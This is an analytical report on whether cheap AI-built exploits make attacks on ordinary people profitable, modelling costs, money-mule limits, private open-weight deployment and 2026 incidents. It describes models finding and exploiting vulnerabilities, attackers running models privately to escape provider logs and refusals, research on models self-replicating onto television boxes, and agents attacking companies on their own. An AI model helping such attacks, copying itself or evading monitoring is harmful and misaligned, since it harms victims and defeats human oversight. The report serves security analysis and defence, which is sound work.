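The fixed cost of developing an exploit once protected obscure software. To see whether models could lower that cost, Carlini and colleagues collected 200 Chrome extensions (small add-on programs for the browser) with fewer than 1,000 users each. They gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to report any vulnerabilities.

The model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, of which 3 described severe flaws and 16 described moderate ones. Running the model cost $270 in total, or $90 for each severe flaw. One extension fetched instructions from a web address whose registration had expired. Anyone who registered the address could have changed what the extension's users saw on other websites, including their bank's.

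If finding a severe flaw costs $90 and the software has at most 1,000 users, the attacker must earn at least 9 cents per user to cover the search. That is slightly less than the 10 to 18 cents criminals once paid for an infected computer, but it leaves out the hours of checking. Carlini and colleagues judged the attack unprofitable. For comparison, they noted that companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 for reports of a similar kind of flaw.

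The checking was necessary because the models of early 2025 couldn't build working attacks from their own reports. Newer models can do this. GLM-5.3, for example, tested and corrected its own attacks on Firefox. An attacker could now use a model to discard most of the false reports from an extension search, and could also pay less for the search itself.

If models can break popular software such as Firefox, criminals have less reason to attack little-used software. Keeping a Firefox attack working for a year would cost about $55,000, which is less than a thirtieth of a cent for each of Firefox's 200 million users, compared with 9 cents per user for an extension. No attacker can reach all 200 million, but one who reached 1% of them would still pay only about 3 cents per person.

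Little-used software is more attractive to attackers when the popular program resists attack, as Chrome did in Epoch AI's experiment. An extension runs inside Chrome and often has permission to read and change web pages, so a flaw in the extension may expose the teacher's bank page even if no one breaks into Chrome itself.

Flaws in obscure software also last longer than flaws in a browser like Firefox. Carlini and colleagues reported every extension flaw to its developer, but only one developer replied and fixed the problem. An attacker who pays for an exploit once may therefore be able to use it for years.

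### Routers, cameras and other home devices

A home may contain a router, a camera, a television box and a few smart appliances, each running software that its owner never sees. Much of this software is more widely used than the device's brand suggests, because manufacturers build different products from the same components. Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that the security company Forescout used AI to examine ten popular versions of one such component, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Forescout's researchers found 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours and estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI.

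A flaw in a shared component may affect many products at once, so there can be many potential victims even when each product sells poorly. Forescout counted flaws, though, and some may be hard to exploit. An attacker may also have to adapt an exploit to each product, which is tedious for a person but suits a model.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well models can do this without help. Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *VEXAIoT*, built a system in which one AI agent looks for weaknesses in connected devices and another exploits them. They tested it in ten attack scenarios, but on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that an agent simply asked to point out vulnerabilities in real firmware, the software built into a device, made guesses that were often wrong and hard to check.

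The agent did better when the researchers had it compare the firmware with the open-source programs the manufacturer had copied and gave it rules for confirming each finding. Manufacturers often copy a program once and then fall behind on its security fixes. A flaw that the original developers fixed years ago may still be in the teacher's router, and the published fix shows where it is.

Attackers may not need a model to find a new flaw. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* that known vulnerabilities with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices. Exploits for these devices were often cheap before AI, and the small income from each device mattered more than the cost of the exploit.

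Carlini and colleagues think models could raise that income. Criminals usually add hacked devices to a botnet because an internet connection is the one thing all of them have. A model could instead check whether a device has a camera or microphone, then watch or listen for something valuable. Carlini and colleagues didn't test this idea, and it would have been expensive. At the $15 they reported for 23 hours of recordings, a month of continuous listening would have cost about $470. Even if the price has since fallen thirtyfold, listening would cost about $16 a month for each home, most of it spent on silence and television. Analysing only speech would reduce the cost, but an attacker would still have to pay to monitor many homes that revealed nothing valuable.

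Home devices might also supply computing power for further attacks. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), both of Anthropic, tested whether AI models could copy themselves onto cheap devices such as Android television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, but they are far too large to run on a television box.

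Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The tests were easier than a real attack because Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Such a program would also take days to double the number of infected devices. At one doubling every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month, which is slow for a worm but fast compared with how often people update a television box.

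For now, a hacked router is probably worth more to criminals for its connection. They can use it to flood websites with traffic, as Mirai's operators did, or send their own traffic through it so that a fraud or an attack appears to come from the teacher's home.

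## What an attack on an ordinary person costs once exploits are cheap

A cheaper exploit doesn't lower the attacker's other costs of reaching the device's owner, evading security software, finding something valuable and turning it into money.

Criminals buy many of the steps in an attack from each other, so researchers can see some of the prices. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) reported prices across the trade in malicious software, from the program itself to access to a single infected computer. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,949 posts on a Russian-language crime forum about *crypters*, which disguise malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined how thieves move stolen money out of bank accounts.

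| Stage | Kind of cost | Example of a price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the exploit | Fixed, but due again for each new version | $1,000 per Firefox version | Ament and colleagues |
| Reaching victims | Per victim | $100–500 per million emails, plus $25–50 for the addresses | *Malware Finances and Operations* |
| Avoiding detection | Fixed, but due every month | $20–3,000 a month | Jeannot and colleagues |
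| Extracting value | Per victim | 40–67 cents to search one mailbox for passwords | Carlini and colleagues |
| Turning it into usable money | Per victim | 10% of each transfer, to a go-between | Florêncio and Herley |

Avoiding detection can cost almost as much as a cheap exploit. The malware's disguise stops working once antivirus companies have seen it, so some sellers renew theirs every 24 to 48 hours. Jeannot and colleagues found that criminals who run continuous campaigns budget $500 to $3,000 a month for this. A licence for the malware adds $125 to $200 a month. Together they cost between $140 and $710 over the 6.7 days that a Firefox version lasts, and the attacker would still have to pay this if the price of the exploit fell from $1,000 to nothing.

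An attack that reads files through the browser without installing a program might not need a crypter. But the attacker would still have to hide the page from companies that scan the web for malicious ones, and would lose access when the victim closed the page.

### What the model's time costs

Open-weight models are cheaper to use than closed models of similar skill, though the difference varies enormously. AISI compared pairs of models using the developers' advertised prices, counting only tasks that both models solved every time.

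| Model | Cost per solved task | Cost of one long intrusion attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $0.28 | $1.19 |
| Opus 4.5 (closed) | $12.50 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $6.12 | about $46 |
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | $15.17 | about $85 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5, while GLM-5.2 was only 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6. These figures cover tasks that a model solves every time, which are the easy ones for it, so they are a poor guide to the price of a hard exploit. In the long attempts, where each model could process 100 million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the simulated network than Opus 4.5, so $1.19 bought a less successful attack. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other companies' servers, whose prices may differ from the advertised ones.

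Semgrep, a company that sells tools for checking code, tested how well GLM-5.3 and other models find real vulnerabilities in open-source programs, which is an earlier step than exploiting them (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, 2026).

### Running a model in private

These are prices for using a model on someone else's servers, where the owner can keep records. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of exposure, on top of the price, was enough to limit criminals' use of closed models. Even an attacker who opened a fake account and got around the model's refusals left a log of targets and methods that investigators could find later.

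Saxe says an attacker could avoid this with "8 H200s in a warehouse somewhere". The H200 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, puts both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 at about 744 billion parameters. (The 320-billion-parameter model is the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash.) At two bytes per parameter, the full model takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the attacker would have to store the parameters less precisely, which makes the model slightly worse.

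Few criminals would need to buy the chips, because they could rent them. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour, or about $1,150 for the 48 hours that Ament and colleagues allowed for each attack on Firefox. That is close to the $1,000 they paid to use the model through ordinary providers. Secrecy would therefore cost little extra for someone who can set up the servers, though a rental company may ask who the customer is. Saxe expects criminals to start selling private access to such models, as they already sell malware, and many attackers could then share one person's eight chips.

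A smaller model might not need a data centre. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night. At half a byte per parameter, it would need about 160 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but possible on an expensive desktop. The same model built a Chrome exploit chain for $20.40 after a researcher pointed it to the flaws.

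In *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* (2026), the cyber insurer Resilience makes a bolder claim about a model less than a tenth of that size. It says a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B fits into 17 gigabytes and scored higher than Opus 4.8 on an independent index of multi-step tasks. Resilience acknowledges that compression hurts performance most on long tasks, but argues that an attacker can let the model retry all night for the price of the electricity.

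The argument works better for some stages than for others. On a home computer, the model wrote 15 to 30 tokens a second, so writing 100 million tokens would take 39 to 77 days. A long attack would take less time than that, because many of the tokens would be text the model reads, which is faster than writing. But an exploit for the current version of Firefox is worth much less after a week. Resilience also cites no test in which the compressed model built an exploit, and its score on a general index is weak evidence that it could. Kimi K3, a far larger model, did well at general tasks but produced no complete exploit on ExploitBench.

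An attacker can, however, use different models for different steps. Developing the exploit takes a strong model, but only has to be done once. Searching files or answering messages has to be done for every victim, but a small model may be good enough for that, as the 20-billion-parameter model in Raz and colleagues' ransomware prototype mostly was. The expensive computing is then a fixed cost that the attacker can spread over many people, and the computing for each additional victim is cheap.

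### How many people the attacker has to reach

An invented example shows how the costs combine. Suppose an attacker sends people to a web page that contains an exploit, then sells access to the computers it breaks into. The profit is

$$\text{profit} = N\,(v \cdot s \cdot y - t) - F$$

Here *N* is the number of people who reach the page, *v* is the share of them running the vulnerable version, *s* is the share of those on whom the exploit works, *y* is the income from each compromised person, *t* is the cost of bringing one person to the page, and *F* is the fixed cost. The attacker breaks even when

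$$N = \frac{F}{v \cdot s \cdot y - t}$$

Suppose *v* is 3%. Firefox has about 200 million users among roughly six billion people online, so about 3% of random visitors would have the vulnerable version if nearly all Firefox users had it. Suppose also that the exploit works half the time and each visitor costs two cents. We can estimate *y* from *Malware Finances and Operations*, which found that access to one infected computer typically sold for $1 to $20, with a median of $5.

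Each visitor then brings in 7.5 cents on average and costs two cents, which leaves 5.5 cents towards the exploit. If the exploit costs $100,000, roughly what Ament and colleagues spent on their whole Firefox project, the attacker needs about 1.8 million visitors to break even. If it costs $1,000, roughly what they spent on each finished attack, about 18,000 are enough.

Only about 270 of the 18,000 visitors would have their computers compromised, compared with about 27,000 people in the larger campaign. Having fewer victims may matter more than the money saved, because a mass attack reveals the exploit to defenders, while an attack on 270 people could well go unnoticed and let the attacker use the same flaw for longer.

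The fall in price helps small attackers most. An attacker who wanted to earn $300,000 would have to bring about 5.5 million people to the page even with the $1,000 exploit, and the same campaign would still have made about $200,000 with the $100,000 exploit. Whether the model is open-weight or closed also makes little financial difference. If a closed model cost 2.5 times as much, the break-even point would rise to about 45,000 visitors, so the main advantage of open weights for the attacker is freedom from filters and logs.

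#### If victims are worth more or less

The result depends heavily on *y*. Rapid7, a security company, found that one computer's stolen data typically cost around $10 on a large criminal marketplace in the first half of 2025. The table keeps the other numbers as they were.

| Income per compromised person | Break-even with a $1,000 exploit | Break-even with a $100,000 exploit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | never | never |
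| $2.50 | 57,000 visitors | 5.7 million visitors |
| $5 | 18,000 visitors | 1.8 million visitors |
| $10 | 7,700 visitors | 770,000 visitors |
| $20 | 3,600 visitors | 360,000 visitors |

An attacker who earns less than $1.33 per person loses money on every visitor, even if the exploit is free. Criminals once paid far less than that for an infected computer, 10 to 18 cents. But *Malware Finances and Operations* found a few records priced at up to $350, depending on how many of the victim's accounts they opened. An attacker who could find people with such valuable records in advance would need very few of them to make a profit.

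#### If visitors cost more or less

The attack also fails at any exploit price if reaching people becomes too expensive. With *y* at $5, that happens once a visitor costs more than 7.5 cents. Emails cost a small fraction of a cent each, but most recipients never open the link. At the prices in *Malware Finances and Operations*, a visitor costs two cents if one recipient in 160 opens the link with the cheapest emails, or one in 36 with the most expensive. Even with the cheapest emails, a visitor costs more than 7.5 cents if fewer than one recipient in 600 opens it.

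Advertising can be cheaper, because an exploit inside an advertisement doesn't need a click. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) cites a 2015 price of 30 cents per thousand views, or 0.03 cents per person. At that price, the break-even point for the $1,000 exploit would fall only from 18,000 people to about 13,000, because the income per person would still be 7.5 cents. Targeting may be more useful to a criminal than the lower price, since advertisers can choose their audience by age or interests and so pay only to reach people likely to have money. The paper found no evidence that ransomware gangs were doing this as of 2017.

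#### If the exploit lasts longer or shorter

An exploit that works for *L* days must bring in its break-even number within those days, so the attacker has to reach this many people a day:

$$\frac{F}{L\,(v \cdot s \cdot y - t)}$$

If a Firefox version lasts 6.7 days and the attack takes between half a day and two days to build, the attack is usable for 4.7 to 6.2 days (*L*). To break even, the $1,000 exploit needs 2,900 to 3,900 visitors a day, and the $100,000 one needs 290,000 to 390,000. If defenders broke the attack after one day, the cheaper exploit would need all 18,000 visitors that day, which a spammer could probably still manage. An attacker who rebuilt it for every version would need about a million visitors a year to cover the cost.

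People who update late extend the exploit's life, but there are fewer of them each week, so *v* falls as *L* grows. For a router that never updates, *v* may hardly fall.

### Getting the money out

The example raises a problem for premise 1. A $100,000 exploit breaks even at 1.8 million visitors, and criminals have sent spam to hundreds of millions of people. If such exploits were on sale, criminals should have been using them on the public all along. Either the invented numbers overstate what criminals would earn, or the price of exploits wasn't what held them back.

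The $5 price buys access to a computer whose owner may have thousands of dollars in the bank. Florêncio and Herley asked why anyone would sell so cheaply, and concluded that breaking in is the easy part. They estimated that stolen bank passwords sold for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, leaving the rest to whoever emptied them. Their estimate uses asking prices, and they stress that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. If many of the passwords on offer never sell, their real value is lower.

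Emptying an account is hard because banks make sure they can reverse transfers that need only a password. In the United States, Regulation E limits a customer's loss to $50 if the customer reports an unauthorised transfer within two days, and the bank has to cover the rest. If a password were enough to make an untraceable, irreversible transfer, a dishonest customer could move their own savings to a hidden account, report a theft and have the bank replace the money. For a transfer they can't reverse, banks therefore usually require the customer to appear in person, show identification and sign.

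Thieves get around this with *money mules*, people who let stolen money pass through their own accounts, often because they think they have been hired as payment agents. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank takes back the $9,000, and the mule, who kept only $900, bears the $8,100 loss.

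Each mule is useful only briefly. Florêncio and Herley cite the journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled a single transfer. At that rate, the passwords collected by Torpig, a single botnet, would have needed about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that mules could handle. If *A* is the number of accounts that thieves can open and *M* is the number of transfers their mules can complete, then

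$$\text{successful thefts} = \min(A, M)$$

As long as *A* is thousands of times larger than *M*, more exploits only increase the number of unused passwords. Florêncio and Herley (2010) had already concluded in *Phishing and Money Mules* that, for the same reason, preventing a few more break-ins wouldn't reduce fraud at all.

This is the main objection to premise 4, and later evidence mostly supports it. Stolen passwords are even more plentiful now. The security company Flashpoint counted 1.7 billion credentials stolen by *infostealers* from January to June 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*). These programs copy saved passwords and login cookies from a computer, and many victims install one themselves. *Tracking What Works* (2026) analysed 53,896 sets of stolen data from about two months of 2025 to work out what had persuaded people to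 download the program. *DarkGram* (2024) found that some criminals even give away files of 10,000 or more passwords on open Telegram channels.

Criminals still have few ways to collect money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) summarises research that found accounts, web traffic and servers were cheap and easy to expand, while payment channels were few and slow to grow. A handful of banks processed nearly all purchases of goods advertised by spam. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) reports that stolen funds still commonly pass through money mules.

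In the break-even example, the shortage affects *y*. Someone who sells access for $5 leaves the cashing out to the buyer, who pays only what the access is worth given how many mules are available. If cheap exploits doubled the supply of hacked computers and the price halved to $2.50, the break-even point for the $1,000 exploit would triple to 57,000 visitors. The extra supply could therefore cancel much of what attackers had gained from cheap exploits.

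The shortage of mules protects the retired teacher's savings much better than it protects the teacher's secrets or internet connection. Florêncio and Herley limited their 2011 argument to the bank accounts of American consumers. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so a thief who finds the key to a victim's wallet doesn't need a mule to make the transfer final, though the thief may still need one to turn the coins into cash. A blackmail victim authorizes the payment and may not want to tell the bank why. An attacker can make money from a hacked router by adding it to a botnet, without touching the owner's bank account.

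### Which stages models have taken over

Defenders of the argument reply that AI lowers the cost of the other stages too. Saxe writes that most of the criminal economy "isn't bottlenecked by any one task" and that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. Irregular argues that a model can change the economics of an attack without carrying out all of it, if it speeds up the steps that hold attackers back. But Irregular is referring to steps that need rare technical skill. If the bottleneck is mules, then by the same reasoning faster exploits will change little.

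The strongest evidence of automation is in conversations with victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend victims before asking them to invest. About 87% of the workforce handled repetitive text conversations, which a model could take over. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said they used AI every day. There were reports of models handling the first contact by themselves, but none of a model managing a whole relationship or scam. Although Resilience warns about laptops, it says AI still affects losses at the companies it insures mainly by speeding up deception.

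In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts to look for automation on criminal forums. They found criminals using AI for opening messages, social media bots, fake websites and romance scams. They found no market for AI services that spread malware, manage botnets or cash out. They thought one would have appeared by then if such services worked well. They also found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or make malware harder to detect. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, another dismissed them, saying a threat analyst would be glad to face such work.

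This is the best available evidence of what ordinary criminals do, but most of it predates the models that matter here. The main analysis stops in January 2026 and a shorter update runs to the middle of the year, while GLM-5.2 came out in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Forum members complained that the open-weight models they could run themselves were slow and much worse than the closed ones. That is no longer a good description. The forums are also open to anyone, so a gang with a working exploit has good reason not to discuss it there.

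Laboratory tests provide strong evidence that models can build exploits, but the evidence that criminals use them to do so is weak. Carlini and colleagues showed that models can also search stolen data, and Flashpoint claims that criminals have now automated the sorting of stolen passwords. Flashpoint sells protection against this, so its claim needs independent support.

Cashing out is the step with the least evidence of automation, but models may be able to do one part of it, recruiting money mules. Criminals recruit mules by talking to them, through false job offers and romance scams. A model that can keep a lonely person talking for weeks can presumably also pose as a friendly employer. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents offer people money for tasks. Listings related to account fraud paid a median of $13 per person, and listings for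 people to lend their identity paid a median of $60 an hour. These medians come from only eight and four listings, respectively, and they show the price of hiring a willing person but not whether a bank would let stolen money through that person's account.

Even if a model does the recruiting, every mule is a real person with identity documents and a bank account, which the bank can freeze after one bad transfer. Models could increase the supply of mules considerably, but they seem unlikely to increase it by anything near the factor of 10,000 in Cisco's estimate, and banks would have time to react.

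### When skilled attackers stop being scarce

Irregular's argument rests on a different shortage, the shortage of skilled attackers. Many organisations implicitly rely on it when they plan their defences. They assume serious attacks will be rare, most attackers will get stuck for lack of skill, and an occasional review will catch the few who don't. If models supply the skill, an attacker can try many targets and needs to succeed only against the weakest, while defenders have to investigate every alarm.

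Ordinary people have no one to investigate security alerts. An attacker with a model can also run two copies of it to attack a bank and a teacher at the same time, and no longer has to choose between them.

Hughes and colleagues give a reason to think that skill mattered less than Irregular supposes. Most cybercrime already relies on ready-made tools that beginners buy or copy without understanding, and the hard part of expanding a criminal business is the dull work of administration, handling customers and getting paid. Exploit kits fit this pattern because one skilled developer could supply many unskilled gangs. The shortage of experts limited the range of software that criminals could attack more than it limited the number of people they could attack.

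If models do end that shortage, the supply of mules will limit how many accounts a gang can empty. Florêncio and Herley expected that thieves who were short of mules would empty only the most promising accounts. A gang that has broken into 1,000 computers but can complete only ten transfers will look for the ten largest balances, which probably won't include the teacher's $5,000. A model can find the largest balances quickly.

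## Who would attack, by what route, and what has been observed

A gang with 1,000 hacked computers and ten money mules will probably leave the retired teacher's savings alone. Other possible attackers include people with much less skill than a gang and people who don't want money. A model that anyone can download helps each of them differently.

### Three kinds of attacker

An organised crime group already has malware, servers and people who launder money. With a model, it can get exploits without a broker or a specialist, and rebuild them whenever the software changes. The group still has to bring victims to the exploit and get the money out. It also has to work quickly, since an exploit for a current browser may last only a week, but AI can help speed up the work. According to CyberInsider, Google found that one profit-seeking attacker used a team of AI agents and took less than six hours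 to build and launch a large operation for stealing login details.

A lone beginner gains more from a model than a skilled attacker does, because the model supplies knowledge the beginner lacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS obtained the hacker's working files. The hacker's instructions were often vague, and the models filled in the rest by looking for exposed systems, identifying possible flaws, writing exploit code and collecting data. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their usage rules.

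The hacker still had to provide a server to attack from and avoid getting caught, but revealed a full name and location by editing a CV on that server. These break-ins were probably easier than an attack on an up-to-date browser. A beginner who can break into companies has little reason to attack the teacher instead, though one case is weak evidence of what other beginners would do.

In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs in real attacks weren't very good. Baker thought criminals wanted to use AI on a massive scale but mostly lacked the skill. GLM-5.3 came out two months later and needs less human help, so Baker's assessment may no longer hold.

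Stalkers and abusive partners don't need to make a profit. Their victims can still be ordinary people in the sense used here, as long as the attacker couldn't have afforded an exploit at pre-AI prices. Someone like this doesn't need money mules or thousands of visitors, but has only one victim, who must be worth the whole fixed cost. If *W* is the most the attacker would pay to get into the victim's device, *p* the chance that the exploit works, *F* the fixed cost and *t* the cost of reaching the victim, the attack is worth it to the attacker when

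$$p\,W > F + t$$

Suppose an exploit works half the time and reaching the victim costs almost nothing. With a $100,000 exploit, access would have to be worth more than $200,000 to the attacker, which rules out nearly everyone. With a $1,000 exploit, the threshold is $2,000. Access might well be worth that much to an obsessed former partner, so cheap exploits could create a kind of attack that hardly existed before.

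The $1,000 figure comes from attacks on Firefox, though. A stalker needs an exploit that works on one particular phone, whereas a gang can ignore visitors whose browsers it can't exploit. An abusive partner who lives with the victim also has cheaper options, such as learning the passcode or installing a monitoring app while the phone is unattended. An exploit is most useful after a separation, when the victim has kept the phone and changed the passwords. The former partner would have to run the model and set up the attack, or pay someone to do it.

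### Routes into a home

The Firefox experiment tested attacks through a web page. An attacker can build a new page and buy advertisements that lead to it, or break into a site people already visit. Antoniuk (2026), in *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*, reports that attackers in Ukraine hid DarkSword, the iPhone exploit chain that spyware vendors had used, in news and government websites. Ukraine's cybersecurity service says they mostly target the phones of soldiers and officials. But a teacher who reads the same news site on a vulnerable iPhone could also be infected, unless the attackers filter the site's visitors.

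A message can link to such a page, or it can attack the app that displays the message, in which case the owner doesn't have to tap anything. Brokers advertise millions of dollars for exploits that need no tap. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on attacking desktop browsers, so its experiments don't show whether an open-weight model could build such an exploit.

An attacker who uses an app or browser extension must usually get the victim to install it, which often takes deception. The attacker can avoid this by exploiting a flaw in an extension the victim already has. Such flaws may become more valuable as browsers gain AI assistants. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes how researchers used a single extension to take over the AI features of five products built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. In some versions of the demonstration, they could reach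 files, sensors and browser data.

Attackers can often reach home routers and cameras directly from the internet, so they don't need the owner to visit a website or install anything. In June, according to Uren, Canada's main intelligence service obtained a court warrant to remove a botnet's malware from servers, home routers and smart devices across the country. The operators allegedly used these devices to make their traffic look like that of ordinary households. A model helps attackers less here than it does with browsers, because so many routers can still be hacked through old flaws that have published fixes.

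Criminals who rely on deception use some of the same routes. The SocGholish criminal network hid fake software updates on hacked websites, and Uren reports that Dutch police cleaned 14,971 such sites in a joint operation with other countries. Visitors had to install the fake update themselves. If a gang with that many sites used a browser exploit instead, it wouldn't have to trick visitors into installing anything.

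### Black October

By early October, GLM-5.3 had been publicly available to download for more than a month, and Lambert treated this as a test of earlier warnings. In April, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said that Mythos Preview "would be an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had become as capable as Mythos Preview, but saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that people who feared open-weight models had in effect predicted that these models would cripple computer systems, and that this prediction looked likely to be wrong.

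Later that month, so many critical flaws became public within a few days that people began calling the month "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) rates their severity 9.2 out of 10 and says that leaked details led to emergency fixes. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) says that the fixes arrived on 21 October, after the first attacks. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

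GitLab, which programmers use to store and develop code, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected 12 years of releases and could let someone without a password run code on servers that organisations manage themselves, according to *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight flaws and incidents from about a week, including Linux vulnerabilities that someone posted in the wrong group chat.

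Nearly everything on Silcock's list concerns servers, online services or programmers' tools. A possible exception is a flaw in musl, a component of many small Linux systems, including the router software OpenWrt. The security company Wiz found the PHP2Shell flaw with AI-assisted *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. This is good evidence that AI can find serious flaws in widely used software, but much weaker evidence that criminals are finding them with open-weight models, because Wiz works for defenders.

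On 30 October, Lambert partly retreated, no longer thinking "fine" was the right word for a world in which criminals had such models. Lambert gave more credit to people who had predicted a new period of instability, and now expected the software industry to have to make expensive changes to how it works. But Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far affected only those running large digital products, "which is good, but could change".

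### Attacks on companies since August

Later reports of AI-assisted attacks also mostly concern companies. Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes and reached subscriber records, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to steal the keys to the cloud servers of Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained such keys from two other companies.

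*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists other incidents from the autumn, not all caused by hackers. They include the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and a breach at the password manager 1Password. Lambert doesn't see the Binance case as a sign of anything new, because hackers have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years.

Such attacks are breaches of companies, even though they can hurt the teacher, whose address may be in the internet provider's records and whose passwords may be stored with 1Password.

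The official warnings were mostly about organisations too. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's restricted release in April, it wrote that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren reads this as a call for organisations to prepare, because the agencies no longer think they can keep these abilities away from criminals. OpenAI started a project that month with the security company Trail of Bits to make open-source software more secure.

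Black October fits these warnings fairly well, but it is a weak test of the argument about ordinary people, as was Lambert's observation that nothing had collapsed. Someone could build a profitable business robbing iPhone owners while hospitals, banks and power stations kept working.

### Whether private AI agents have changed criminal work

In June, about a week after the release of GLM-5.2, Saxe predicted that criminals would change how they work once they could run AI agents that no company was watching. A criminal could direct a team of agents through a break-in and check on them now and then. Saxe thought the breakthrough in automation would probably come in 2026.

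Saxe's main example of a crime against individuals was a scam in which an agent keeps up a long false relationship with the victim. This relies on deception rather than software exploits, so Saxe could be right about criminal work even if cheap exploits made no difference to the teacher. Saxe also expected private agents to find zero-days and develop reliable exploits for them, but discussed this mainly as a way to break into networks and move through them.

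Google's evidence supports part of the prediction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that act on their own. Criminals had begun using AI for exploits before GLM-5.2. In May, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reported that Google had for the first time identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

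But the move to private models seems far from complete. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that, according to Google, underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. If criminals could get everything they wanted from open-weight models, they would presumably pay less for stolen access to closed ones. They may prefer the stronger closed models even though providers log their use, or they may lack the computing power to run open-weight models themselves. In one break-in, an attacker used the victim's cloud account to set up AI services and then tried to get more chips.

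Misuse of closed models has become more serious as well. In June, Anthropic reported on 832 accounts it had shut down for malicious hacking. Raj reports in *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* that the share Anthropic rated medium or high risk had risen from 33% to 56% in a year. These people used a monitored service and got caught, so they may not resemble criminals who run a model privately.

### Attacks on people's iPhones

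Criminals are already using exploits on ordinary people, on a larger scale than Lambert's remark about large digital products suggests. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) describe an operation that buys online advertisements and attacks the iPhones of people who tap them. If the phone runs a vulnerable version of iOS, Apple's phone software, the attack works while the page loads, and the victim doesn't have to download or approve anything. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026, they linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation, which targeted people in over 47 countries.

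The exploits steal stored passwords, messages, photos, and the recovery phrases that give control of cryptocurrency wallets. Targeting wallets fits the earlier point that thieves with too few money mules should prefer cryptocurrency to bank accounts.

Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that free online checks by the security company iVerify found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' devices. About 75% of iVerify's detections involved criminals using the exploit kits Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest involved commercial spyware. If the same split applies to consumers, criminals accounted for about one infection per 1,250 scans.

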